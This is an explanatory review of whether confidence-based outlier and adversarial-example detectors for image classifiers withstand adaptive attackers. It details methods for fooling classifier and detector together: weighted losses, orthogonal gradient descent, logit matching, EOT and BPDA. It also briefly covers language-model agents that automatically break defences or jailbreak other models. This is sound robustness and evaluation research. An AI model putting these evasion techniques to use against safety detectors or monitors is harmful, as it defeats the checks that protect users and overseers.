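# Do confidence-based outlier detectors survive attackers who target the detector as well as the classifier?

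## What a confidence-based detector is and what an attacker must do to fool it

An image classifier assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. A digit classifier will return a digit even for a photograph of a horse, because its list has no entry for "none of these". A confidence-based detector adds that option by computing a score for each input that should track how reliable the classifier's answer is. If the score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off, the system rejects the input or passes it to a person.

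Engineers use confidence-based detectors to catch inputs that are unlike anything in the training data or that someone has tampered with. But anyone who can alter an input to mislead the classifier can also alter it to mislead the detector.

### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

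p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_i is the logit of class i and K is the number of classes. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Suppose a three-class classifier gives a picture the logits (2, 1, 0). The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier correctly picks class 1 with confidence 0.665. An attacker then alters the pixels slightly so that the logits become (0, 6, 0). Class 2 now has probability 403.4/405.4, or 0.995, and the true class has about 0.002. A detector that rejects every picture with confidence below 0.6 accepts both pictures. If the defender raises the threshold to 0.9, the detector rejects the original picture and accepts the altered one. No confidence threshold can accept the original and reject the altered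 picture, because the altered picture has the higher confidence.

High confidence is easy to produce because the softmax exponential turns a modest gap between logits into a very large ratio between probabilities. It can arise without any attacker. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for such cases and produced images that mean nothing to people but that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence.

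A classifier's confidence is a poor estimate of its chance of being right, but it is much better at ranking inputs by how likely the classifier is to be right. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The network averaged 80% confidence on the test pictures it got wrong, yet a randomly chosen correct answer still had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. This is why the classifier's confidence became the baseline for later detectors.

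### Tampered inputs and unfamiliar inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write C(x) for the class a network assigns to x. If C(x) = l for a natural picture x, then x' is an adversarial example when it is close to x and C(x') ≠ l.

Experimenters measure closeness with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean distance across all pixel values. The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum allowed value of the chosen norm. Under L∞, a budget of 8/255 means that no colour value can change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the cap rests on the assumption that such a small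 change does not alter the true class. Without a cap, the attacker could replace the horse with a truck, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a kind of input absent from the training data, like the horse shown to the digit classifier. It can occur without any tampering. None of the classifier's labels is correct for it, so the only correct outcome is to reject it.

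Confidence is far better at detecting ordinary misclassifications and OOD inputs than attacks. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested it on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. On clean pictures, confidence ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 92% of the time, and it ranked an ordinary picture above a photograph of a house number 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. They also tested projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient of a loss and clips the result back into the budget. Confidence ranked a clean picture above an attacked one only 37% of the time at a budget of 2/255, 10.5% at 4/255 and 2.3% at 8/255. The attacked pictures usually received higher confidence than the clean ones, even though the attack was not designed to fool a detector.

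### A score, a threshold and a second score

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the combined system as a rule that returns the classifier's answer f(x) if the certainty score M(x) is at least the threshold t, and "don't know" otherwise. Work on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs often reverses the sign, so that a high score g(x) means a suspicious input and the system rejects whenever g(x) > τ. The two conventions are equivalent. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also rejects more legitimate inputs. Defenders commonly set it by deciding what share of ordinary inputs they are willing to reject, often 5%.

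M can be the classifier's confidence. Pang and colleagues tried this on a standard CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 95.36% of clean test pictures and 0.22% of pictures attacked with ten steps of PGD. They rejected low-confidence inputs, setting the threshold to reject at most 5% of the correctly classified ones. Accuracy on the attacked pictures fell from 0.22% to 0.18%. For a network with adversarial training, which uses attacks generated against the model as it learns, rejection raised accuracy under attack from 53.58% to 57.23%.

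Results like these are why some systems add a second confidence measure, meaning any score besides the classifier's own confidence that they use to decide whether to reject an input. Some designs train an extra network to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Others measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal features, often using the Mahalanobis distance, or check whether the prediction stays the same after a small rotation or blur. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) combine three signals in *TriScore*, reasoning that a detector with only one has little else to use when a shift leaves that signal unchanged.

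A second score's usefulness depends on what it is computed from. In Kalita and Singh's tests, the energy score, which is computed from the same logits as confidence, failed when confidence did. At 8/255, it ranked attacked and clean pictures in the right order 2.2% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. But the attack targeted only the classifier, so the Mahalanobis result applies only to an attacker who ignores that score.

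### What counts as a successful attack

Once a detector is in place, a wrong answer is no longer enough. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, state two conditions that a single input must meet together: the classifier assigns it to a wrong class, and the detector passes it as ordinary. With the budget included, the attacker needs an x' such that

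f(x') ≠ y, g(x') ≤ τ and ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the true class of x. If the detector only thresholds confidence, the wrong class and the acceptance come together, as when the attacker in the softmax example pushed one logit up to 6. With a different score they may conflict, and an attacker who pursues both, usually by following gradients of the classifier's loss and the detector's score, can find that progress on one undoes progress on the other.

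A tampered input does no harm if the classifier still gets it right. Pang and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks correctly classify more than half of adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10. They conclude that a detector for such a network should reject the inputs that the network misclassifies, whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

An attacker can try to make an OOD detector accept an outlier or reject an ordinary input. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) illustrates both attacks with a system for which CIFAR-10 pictures, such as one of a horse, are ordinary and a handwritten four is an outlier. The attacker can alter the four by some δ within the budget until g(x + δ) ≤ τ, and the system then accepts it and gives it one of the ten labels. Or the attacker can alter the horse until g(x + δ) > τ, and the system rejects a picture that it should have classified.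 If the detector uses confidence, the attacker disguises an outlier by sharpening the softmax output into a single peak, and gets an ordinary picture rejected by flattening the output towards equal probabilities.

In both cases the attacker targets only the detector. Every label for the handwritten four is wrong, so it doesn't matter which one the classifier outputs. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) notes that gradient attacks here therefore tend to follow the gradient of the OOD score rather than the gradient of the classification loss.

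The harm depends on which way the attacker fools the detector. Lyons Keenan and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that slows down when its detector flags fog as unfamiliar. An attack that makes the fog look ordinary would keep the car from slowing down, while the reverse attack could make it brake on a clear road. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) carried out both kinds of attack on image detectors with small pixel changes, even when the detectors used large pretrained models. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) covers both directions by defining the task so that the attacker may perturb ordinary inputs and outliers alike.

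### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner, following earlier work on evasion attacks, test detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge.

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | How a tester imitates the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | The classifier, but not that a detector exists | Attack the bare classifier, then check whether the detector catches the results |
| Limited knowledge | The type of detector and how its makers trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data | Train a substitute in the same way on separate data, attack it, and try the results on the real system |
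| Perfect knowledge | Everything, including the detector's parameters | Attack the classifier and the detector together |

Each level of attacker knowledge includes the one below it, so a detector that fails against a zero-knowledge attacker will also fail against better-informed ones, and a detector that withstands a perfect-knowledge attacker will withstand the others. Testing against a limited-knowledge attacker therefore adds information only when the detector stops the zero-knowledge attacker but not the perfect-knowledge one.

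An attacker with limited knowledge of a detector can fool it almost as well as one with perfect knowledge. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector caught every attacked image when the attack was not designed to evade it. Adding a small penalty on the distance score to the attack reduced detection to zero, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. The same images also got past a detector fitted to entirely different data, so the attacker needed to know only that the detector used feature distances, not its parameters.

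Security researchers judge a defence against an attacker with perfect knowledge of it. One reason Carlini and colleagues give is Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that says to assume the enemy knows how the system works. A defence may still keep a secret, as encryption keeps its key, but the defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. A network's weights are poorly suited to being such a secret, since replacing them means training again. Carlini and colleagues call success against an attacker who has never heard of the detector "an absolute bare-minimum" that gives no sign of resistance to anything stronger. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) allows more room for secrets, but says a compelling test should at least grant the attacker the model's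 architecture, its training algorithm and the ability to query it.

Testing against an attacker with full knowledge of the system is useful even to someone who expects no attacker, because random testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing the failure. An adversary who searches for it gives a much better idea of the worst case. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), full-knowledge evaluation became the most common kind in robustness research because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures robustness most accurately. Real attackers rarely know everything, which is a fair reason to report weaker settings as well.

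An adaptive attack is designed to defeat the whole defence, including the detector. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detectors may look effective against fixed attacks but fail when the attacker's objective includes their score.

### Measuring a detector

Accuracy, the share of inputs that the detector sorts correctly into good and bad, can be a nearly meaningless measure when attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 inputs are attacks. A detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but catches no attacks, while a useful detector that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly rejects 50 of the 990 ordinary inputs is only 94.9% accurate.

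Accuracy can mislead even when a test set has equal numbers of attacked and ordinary inputs. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful or entirely useless. With 500 inputs of each kind, a detector that catches 100 attacks and rejects no ordinary inputs scores 60%. A detector that catches all 500 attacks but rejects 400 ordinary inputs also scores 60%, though it would be unusable in practice.

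Two rates distinguish these cases. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector rejects (0% and 80% in the two examples). The true positive rate is the share of bad inputs that it rejects (20% and 100%). Both depend on the threshold, so Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Some papers instead count an accepted correct answer as the "positive". In those papers, a true positive rate of 95% means that the system rejects 5% of correctly classified inputs.

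AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random bad input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Suppose three ordinary inputs have suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two bad inputs have 0.3 and 0.7. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. The percentages from Kalita and Singh above are AUROCs, and a value like 0.023 means that almost all pairs are in the wrong order.

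AUROC also doesn't measure whether the attack changed the classifier's answer. Kalita and Singh also attacked a score that measures whether a prediction stays stable under six mild image changes. At a budget of 4/255, an attack on the classifier alone changed 98% of predictions, and the stability score detected it with an AUROC of 0.81. When the attacker's objective put a heavy weight on stability, the AUROC fell to 0.09, but only 6% of these attacks still changed the prediction. Bryniarski and colleagues avoid this problem by counting an attack as successful only if it produces the wrong class they aimed for and gets past the detector at a stated false positive rate, such as 5%.

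Robust accuracy with detection is a single score for the whole system that includes the same requirement. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) defines the corresponding error rate. An input counts as a success if the system classifies the clean input correctly and, for every change within the budget, either rejects the changed input or classifies it correctly. Suppose a system classifies 90 of 100 clean pictures correctly, but for 35 of those 90, some allowed change makes it accept a wrong answer. Its robust accuracy with detection is 55%. A system that rejects everything scores zero, because rejecting a clean picture counts as an error.

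This definition does not count rejecting a perturbed picture as an error, so it leaves out attacks that make ordinary inputs look like outliers. The definition also covers every change within the budget, which is more than anyone can test, so running attacks gives only an upper bound on the true figure. A better attack could always lower that bound.

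## How a detector is tested by an attacker who knows about it

A detector can appear strong in a test just because the attack was weak. To tell whether it is actually strong, a tester needs a good attack on the classifier and detector together. Most of the work is in choosing a loss, which is a number that an algorithm can steadily reduce until it finds an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts.

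### Projected gradient descent

Most of these attacks build on PGD. Against a classifier alone, the usual loss for an attacker who wants a particular wrong class t is the cross-entropy, −log p_t. It is large when the classifier gives t a low probability and approaches zero as that probability approaches one. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. Each step of PGD goes a little way against this gradient:

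x_{i+1} = Π(x_i − α∇L(x_i))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the budget. Under the L∞ norm, Π clips each pixel value separately. With a budget of 8, a value that started at 100 can range from 92 to 108. Four upward steps of 2 take it to 108, and clipping cancels a fifth. An attacker who will accept any wrong class runs an untargeted attack, which raises the cross-entropy of the true class instead.

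Clipping can enforce the perturbation budget because the budget is a box around the original picture. A detector adds a second condition, g(x') ≤ τ. The inputs that satisfy it form an irregular region, and no simple rule moves an input back into it, so the attacker has to include the detector in the loss.

### Treating rejection as an extra class

Carlini and Wagner did this by turning the classifier and detector into a single classifier with one more class. Their basic attack looks for the smallest change that works, so it minimises

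‖x' − x‖² + c·ℓ(x'), where ℓ(x') = max(max_{i≠t} Z_i − Z_t, −κ).

Z_i is the logit of class i. The loss ℓ falls as the target's logit rises relative to the largest other logit, and stops falling once the target leads by κ. A larger κ produces more confident wrong answers. A binary search sets the constant c, because the label does not change if c is too small, and the picture ends up far from the original if c is too large.

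To include a detector with output Z_D, which is positive when it rejects, they keep the N ordinary logits and add one for "rejected":

G_{N+1} = (Z_D + 1) · max_j Z_j

Suppose the classifier's logits are (5, 2, 1). If Z_D is 0.4, the new entry is 1.4 × 5 = 7, the highest of the four, and the combined classifier G outputs "rejected". If Z_D is −0.4, the new entry is 0.6 × 5 = 3, and class 1 wins as before. This construction requires the largest ordinary logit to be positive. The attacker can run the basic attack unchanged on G, because any input that G assigns to class t also gets past the detector.

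Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is mostly linear. If the loss varied over several orders of magnitude, no single c would suit the whole search. They met this problem with a detector that runs the network many times, switching off random units each time, and rejects inputs on which the outputs vary. Its score depends on probabilities, which vary far more in size than logits, and it still caught 60% of attacked pictures when they used the attack on G. They then fixed several random versions of the network and minimised the sum of the versions' ordinary losses. If every version classifies an input as t with high confidence, the outputs hardly vary. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, so a tester who used only the first loss would have badly overrated the detector.

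They also used a two-stage search, which first finds a picture that fools the classifier, then starts from that picture and adds a penalty for being detected. Each stage can have its own value of c. Against a detector that measures how typical an input's internal features are, the penalty dropped to zero once the picture was more typical than half the training set, so the attacker spent no further effort making it more typical.

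### The weighted sum and its wasted budget

A more common approach is to run PGD on a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's score:

L(x') + λg(x')

If λ is too small, the search tends to end with a picture that the classifier gets wrong but the detector rejects. If λ is too large, the detector accepts the picture but the classifier still gets it right.

A tester can try many values of λ, but Bryniarski and colleagues point out that in the worst case none of them works. The same λ has to suit both the start and the end of the search, and the gradients may change size in between. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the size of the cross-entropy gradient is often 10⁻⁵ or less when a classifier is confident, but can reach 1 when its top two classes are nearly tied.

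Suppose an untargeted attack starts from a picture that the classifier gets right with high confidence, and the detector's gradient has size 1 throughout. At the start, λ must be around 10⁻⁵ or smaller for the classifier's gradient to have much influence on the step. Near the decision boundary, where the classifier is about to change its answer, a λ of 10⁻⁵ gives the detector only a hundred-thousandth of the classifier's influence. A λ of 1 would balance the two there, but it might prevent the search from ever reaching the boundary.

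Bryniarski and colleagues use the term "perturbation waste" for the typical result, in which the attack fools either the classifier or the detector by more than it needs to and fails to fool the other. For example, suppose the detector rejects scores above 0, and an attacked picture scores −3 but is still classified correctly. The attack lowered the score further than necessary, using up perturbation budget that it needed to fool the classifier.

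### Selective and orthogonal gradient descent

Selective gradient descent, the first of two remedies that Bryniarski and colleagues propose, works at each step on a condition that is not yet met, so it needs no λ. The attacker first checks whether the classifier outputs t, then follows the gradient of L if it doesn't and the gradient of g if it does.

The two gradients can still conflict, so that each step undoes part of the last. For example, if an image has only two pixels, with ∇L = (3, 1) and ∇g = (−2, 1), a step of size 0.1 against ∇L changes the pixels by (−0.3, −0.1). To first order, that lowers L by 1.0 but raises g by 0.5.

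Orthogonal gradient descent removes the conflict by subtracting from ∇L the part that lies along ∇g:

∇L − (∇L·∇g / ‖∇g‖²)∇g = (3, 1) − (−5/5)(−2, 1) = (1, 2)

The result is perpendicular to ∇g, since 1 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = 0. A step of size 0.1 against it changes the pixels by (−0.1, −0.2). This lowers L by 0.5, half as much as the same size step against ∇L would, and leaves g unchanged to first order. Once the classifier outputs t, the attacker instead removes from ∇g the part along ∇L, which gives (−0.5, 1.5). A step against that lowers g and, to first order, leaves L unchanged.

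The weighted sum also gives the direction (1, 2) when λ = 1, because (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2). It gives the direction (−0.5, 1.5) when λ = 2. So even at a single point, the right weight depends on which condition still fails, and orthogonal gradient descent in effect recalculates that weight at every step.

Orthogonal descent relies on an approximation, "unchanged to first order", that is good only for small steps. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction leaves nothing and the search stalls. Orthogonal descent also doesn't always do better than selective descent. With a budget of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, selective descent beat one detector 83% of the time and orthogonal descent 37%. Against another detector, set to reject half of all ordinary inputs, orthogonal descent succeeded 93% of the time and selective descent about 50%. Bryniarski and colleagues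 warn against applying their attack blindly to new defences.

### Copying an ordinary picture

Standard attacks often leave traces that a detector can pick up. PGD keeps raising the target class's probability for as long as it runs, so it produces unusually confident wrong answers. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops at the smallest change that works, so the images it produces lie unusually close to the decision boundary, where a little random noise can change the classifier's answer. Some detectors look for these traces, but the traces result from how particular attacks work, and an attacker can aim for ordinary confidence instead.

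Logit matching is a simple way to attack the classifier and the detector together. The attacker picks an ordinary picture x_t from another class and uses PGD to perturb the input into an x' that minimises ‖z(x') − z(x_t)‖², where z(x) is the list of logits for x. If the match is close, the classifier gives x' the class of x_t with about the same confidence, and any score computed from the logits is also about the same. Feature matching does this with the activations of an inner layer, for detectors that use those. Both attacks have a single objective, so the attacker doesn't need to tune a weight λ between a classifier loss and a detector loss.

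Tramèr and colleagues attacked several detectors with logit matching, which perturbs an image so that the classifier's logits match those of an image from another class. They expect this to work less well on adversarially trained classifiers, because earlier work found it hard to match logits on such networks with a small perturbation. They left open how well a detector that was defeated by logit matching would work with a robust classifier.

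The attackers also tried a cruder search against a detector with two checks. It rejected inputs whose predictions changed under random noise, and inputs that were too hard to turn into adversarial examples. The second check catches inputs on which the classifier is overconfident. The attackers first made an adversarial example that the classifier labelled with very high confidence, then did a binary search along the straight line between it and the original picture. They moved towards the original if the confidence at a point was too high, and back towards the adversarial example if the prediction was too sensitive to noise. This usually found a point that passed both checks.

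### Randomness and parts without a gradient

Some defences add noise or discard random pixels before they compute a score, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging the gradient over many random draws before each step of the search. The original evaluation of one randomised defence instead averaged the finished perturbations from several separate attacks, but averaging failed attacks is unlikely to produce a successful one.

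EOT does not help much if the attack optimizes the wrong loss. The original evaluation of one noise-based detector combined EOT with ordinary PGD, and the detector still caught most of the adversarial examples because the classifier was overconfident on them. When Tramèr and colleagues combined EOT with logit matching, the detector caught none.

Other defences contain a step that has no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) computes the output with the real step and the gradient with a smooth substitute. For a step that cleans up a picture, the substitute can often be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, because cleaning is meant to change the picture only a little. The substitute has to be close to the real step, but Tramèr and colleagues found that the identity was not always close in one defence whose makers had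 used it this way. They recommend BPDA only for functions that are already almost differentiable.

An attacker can also attack the model without using its gradients. If a defender rounds the logits very finely, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but an attacker can still estimate the slope by comparing the outputs at two slightly different inputs. Other attacks use only the predicted class. Testers sometimes skip gradient-free attacks because they consider gradient attacks the strongest available, which is a mistake when the defence interferes with gradients.

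### Consistent losses and one target at a time

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. Many losses that look reasonable are inconsistent. One defence had a separate detector for each class and predicted the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its makers attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes. If the true class scores 5 and two wrong classes score 3 and 1, adding 10 to every score raises this objective from 3 to 13, but the defence still predicts the true class. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore fail with this objective.

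The weighted sum of L and g is inconsistent for the same reason, since it can improve through g alone while the classifier's prediction remains correct.

A multi-targeted attack tries each wrong class in turn and keeps the best result, so with ten classes it runs nine attacks per picture. Against a defence with one detector per class, Tramèr and colleagues first raise the target's logit until it leads by a small margin, then raise the score of that class's detector. Fixing the target avoids a problem with untargeted attacks, where the classifier's answer may switch from one wrong class to another midway and the progress made on the first class's detector no longer helps.

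### Standards for a convincing test

Carlini and Wagner ended their 2017 study with recommendations that they admitted might seem obvious, but most of the papers they had examined did not follow them. They advised researchers to use a strong iterative attack and to show that an attacker with full knowledge fails. They also recommended testing on more than MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because several detectors that helped on MNIST did nothing on CIFAR-10. Finally, they asked researchers to release their code, which had not been released for seven of the ten detectors.

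Carlini and colleagues give broader guidelines. They require a defence to state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, because without one no experiment could contradict the defender's claim. Attackers must also stay within the threat model. For example, if a defender claims resistance to L2 changes of up to 1.5, a larger change does not count as a break. Running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because their designers tuned them against older defences. The second half of the paper is a checklist of common errors, which they meant to keep updating. Tramèr and colleagues cite the paper for two of its checks, which are to plot accuracy against the attacker's budget and to test whether more steps and restarts make the attack stronger.

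By 2020 the habit of adaptive testing had spread. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences faced adaptive attacks from their own makers in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet their team got past all 13 published defences it examined, most of which had come with adaptive tests. The attacks it used were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried, and it drew six pieces of advice from them:

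- If the whole defence is differentiable, attack all of it, including any pre-processing, and avoid extra loss terms.
- If the defence has many parts, find the one or two that matter and aim at those.
- Choose an objective that is easy to optimise, for instance by matching features or attacking one class at a time.
- Check that the loss is consistent.
- Try different kinds of optimiser, including ones that need no gradients, and give them enough steps.
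- If the defence includes adversarial training, train it on a strong adaptive attack, because a network trained on weak attacks will not resist stronger ones.

Simple attacks are preferable partly for practical reasons. The makers of one detector attacked it by optimizing a sum of four loss terms. When such an attack fails, the cause could be any of the terms or the balance between them, so the failure is weak evidence that the detector is robust.

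Bryniarski and colleagues write their attack success rate at a false positive rate of N% as SR@N. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of the pictures reach the chosen wrong class and the detector catches none of them, or that all of them reach it and the detector catches 6%. They also report SR@50, where the detector rejects half of all ordinary inputs. Few defenders would accept such a detector, so if an attack still succeeds at that setting, no practical threshold will stop it.

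### Signs that an attack has failed

Low success rates can come from a good defence or a broken attack. Tramèr and colleagues describe several patterns that point to the attack.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| An attack with no budget limit succeeds less than 100% of the time | A bug, or a loss that does not match the goal |
| An adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence | The attacker has not adapted to the part that matters |
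| More steps or restarts keep lowering accuracy | The search stopped too early |
| A single-step attack works where a many-step attack fails | The gradient is misleading |
| Two similar losses give very different success rates | Badly scaled gradients or a coding error |
| Accuracy stays high at an enormous budget | The defence hides its gradients |

The first sign is the clearest because an attacker with no limit on changes to a picture could replace it with an ordinary one from another class. The detector would have to accept this replacement about as often as it accepts any ordinary picture, so if the attack succeeds less often than that, its search is at fault. The last sign is similar. One group reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That budget lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey, on which a ten-class classifier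 can do no better than about 10%.

Stopping an attack too early can make a defence look much stronger than it is. One defence, a group of networks that vote together, had a reported accuracy of 48% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues lowered this by changing only the attack's settings. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, then running 50 steps reduced it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three restarts to 7%. In another case, an attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and 32% with another. The gap would normally be a few points. The defenders' version of PGD lacked the usual operation that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so one loss produced extremely small steps.

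An evaluation can be wrong without showing any of these signs. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning in the published tests of the noise-based detector that logit matching later defeated. By contrast, their attacks on the defence with one detector per class left accuracy well above zero, and doubling the steps and adding restarts lowered it by only one more percentage point. They took this, together with the defence's simple design, as evidence that their measurement was close to its true robustness.

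### Can software design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They argued, in an informal "no-free-lunch theorem", that for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They also noted that AutoAttack, a widely used package of four fixed attacks, had only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely, and that it could not be applied directly to many detectors.

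A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the work of designing these attacks. Their tool, A³, searches over combinations of known attack components. It first tries to make the network easier to attack by removing layers or replacing them with smooth substitutes. It then tries different attack algorithms, settings and losses on a small sample of pictures, keeps the best quarter, retests those on more pictures, and repeats until one is left. Finally, it looks for another attack that works on the pictures the first one missed.

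On 10 of 24 defences, A³ found between 3 and 51 percentage points more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. The largest gain came on a detector that rejects inputs with low confidence. AutoAttack left its robust accuracy at 78%, while A³ reduced it to 40% with a sequence of three attacks and 27% with eight. The detector's makers had already reduced it to 32% with their own adaptive attacks. For another detector, A³ selected a fairly weak form of PGD, which worked because it did not produce overconfident answers. This reduced robust accuracy to 3%, but an expert's attack had already reduced it to 0%. Yao and colleagues accept that A³ can only search the attack components people give it, and that experts still have to invent new kinds of attack.

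Language models can in principle go further, because they can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises and 51 taken from researchers' own code. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its original level. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. The best single model named in the paper, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defences.

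An earlier version of the study, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where the agents got stuck across four stages: running the defence, making it differentiable, trying a single gradient step, and extending that to full PGD. The best model at the time completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Many failures came from awkward code, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow. Others concerned the attack itself, and the model never found a fix when gradients existed but pointed in useless directions. The best single-model result rose from 21% to 30% between the March and July versions, so these early figures should not be taken as an upper limit.

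In *Claudini* (2026), an automated research system built on language-model agents developed full-knowledge attacks on other language models, meant to make them break their rules or follow planted instructions. The attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents mostly recombined known ideas, much as A³ does, and even tuning the settings of old attacks brought large gains. The study did not cover image classifiers or detectors, so it is only indirect evidence that agents could develop stronger attacks on them.

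The no-free-lunch argument is strongest against a fixed package such as AutoAttack, which a defender can stop without becoming robust. It is weaker against an agent that studies each defence and adapts its attack, as human experts do. Tramèr and colleagues' practical advice still holds. An automated attack that succeeds within the stated budget shows that the detector is broken, even if no expert was involved, but if the attack fails, the tester still has to find out why.

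## Outside retests of the first ten detectors

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner retested ten detectors from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples. Several of those papers had relied on two weak attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels at a time. Carlini and Wagner used their own stronger attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. It has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so it can nearly always succeed, but a good detector can force the attacker to make a larger change. They measured this change, called the distortion, as an average L2 distance.

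Attacks on an undefended network needed an average distortion of 2.05 to succeed on MNIST digits. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, that is about 0.07 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.169, or about 0.003 per colour value, which is less than one step on a scale from 0 to 255. A detector can therefore force an attacker to use several times as much distortion on CIFAR-10 without making the change visible.

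Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their papers suggested even when the attacker did not know about them. Against an attacker who knew everything, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two added a useful amount only on simple images.

### Second networks

Three of the detectors used a neural network to recognise attacks. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave the classifier an extra class and trained it to assign adversarial examples to that class. On MNIST, this method caught over 99% of fast-gradient pictures and 84% of JSMA pictures. Gong and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to tell attacked pictures from ordinary ones. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, also trained a separate network, but it took the outputs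 of the classifier's inner layers as input instead of the picture.

Carlini and Wagner retrained the first two detectors on pictures made with their stronger attack. On MNIST, the detectors then caught about 98% of new pictures from an attacker who did not know about them. On CIFAR-10, they caught 70% of attacks but also rejected 40% of ordinary pictures, which already made them useless. An attacker who knew about the detectors succeeded every time on MNIST, and the average distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26 against the detector that uses an extra class and 2.31 against the one that uses a separate network.

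Metzen's detector caught 99% of the simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. They found the detector very hard to train, so a more skilful attempt might have done somewhat better. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector needed a distortion of 0.227 instead of 0.169, but even the larger distortion is invisible.

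Carlini and Wagner judged detectors that use a second network to be the least effective of all the designs. If small changes can fool one network, it is not surprising that they can fool two at once.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of pictures varies and ranks them from most to least variation. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, divided a picture's coefficient along each direction by the usual spread in that direction. Attacked pictures had abnormally variable coefficients along the lowest-ranked directions. Using this variability to detect attacks gave an AUROC of 1.00 on MNIST and at least 0.93 on CIFAR-10.

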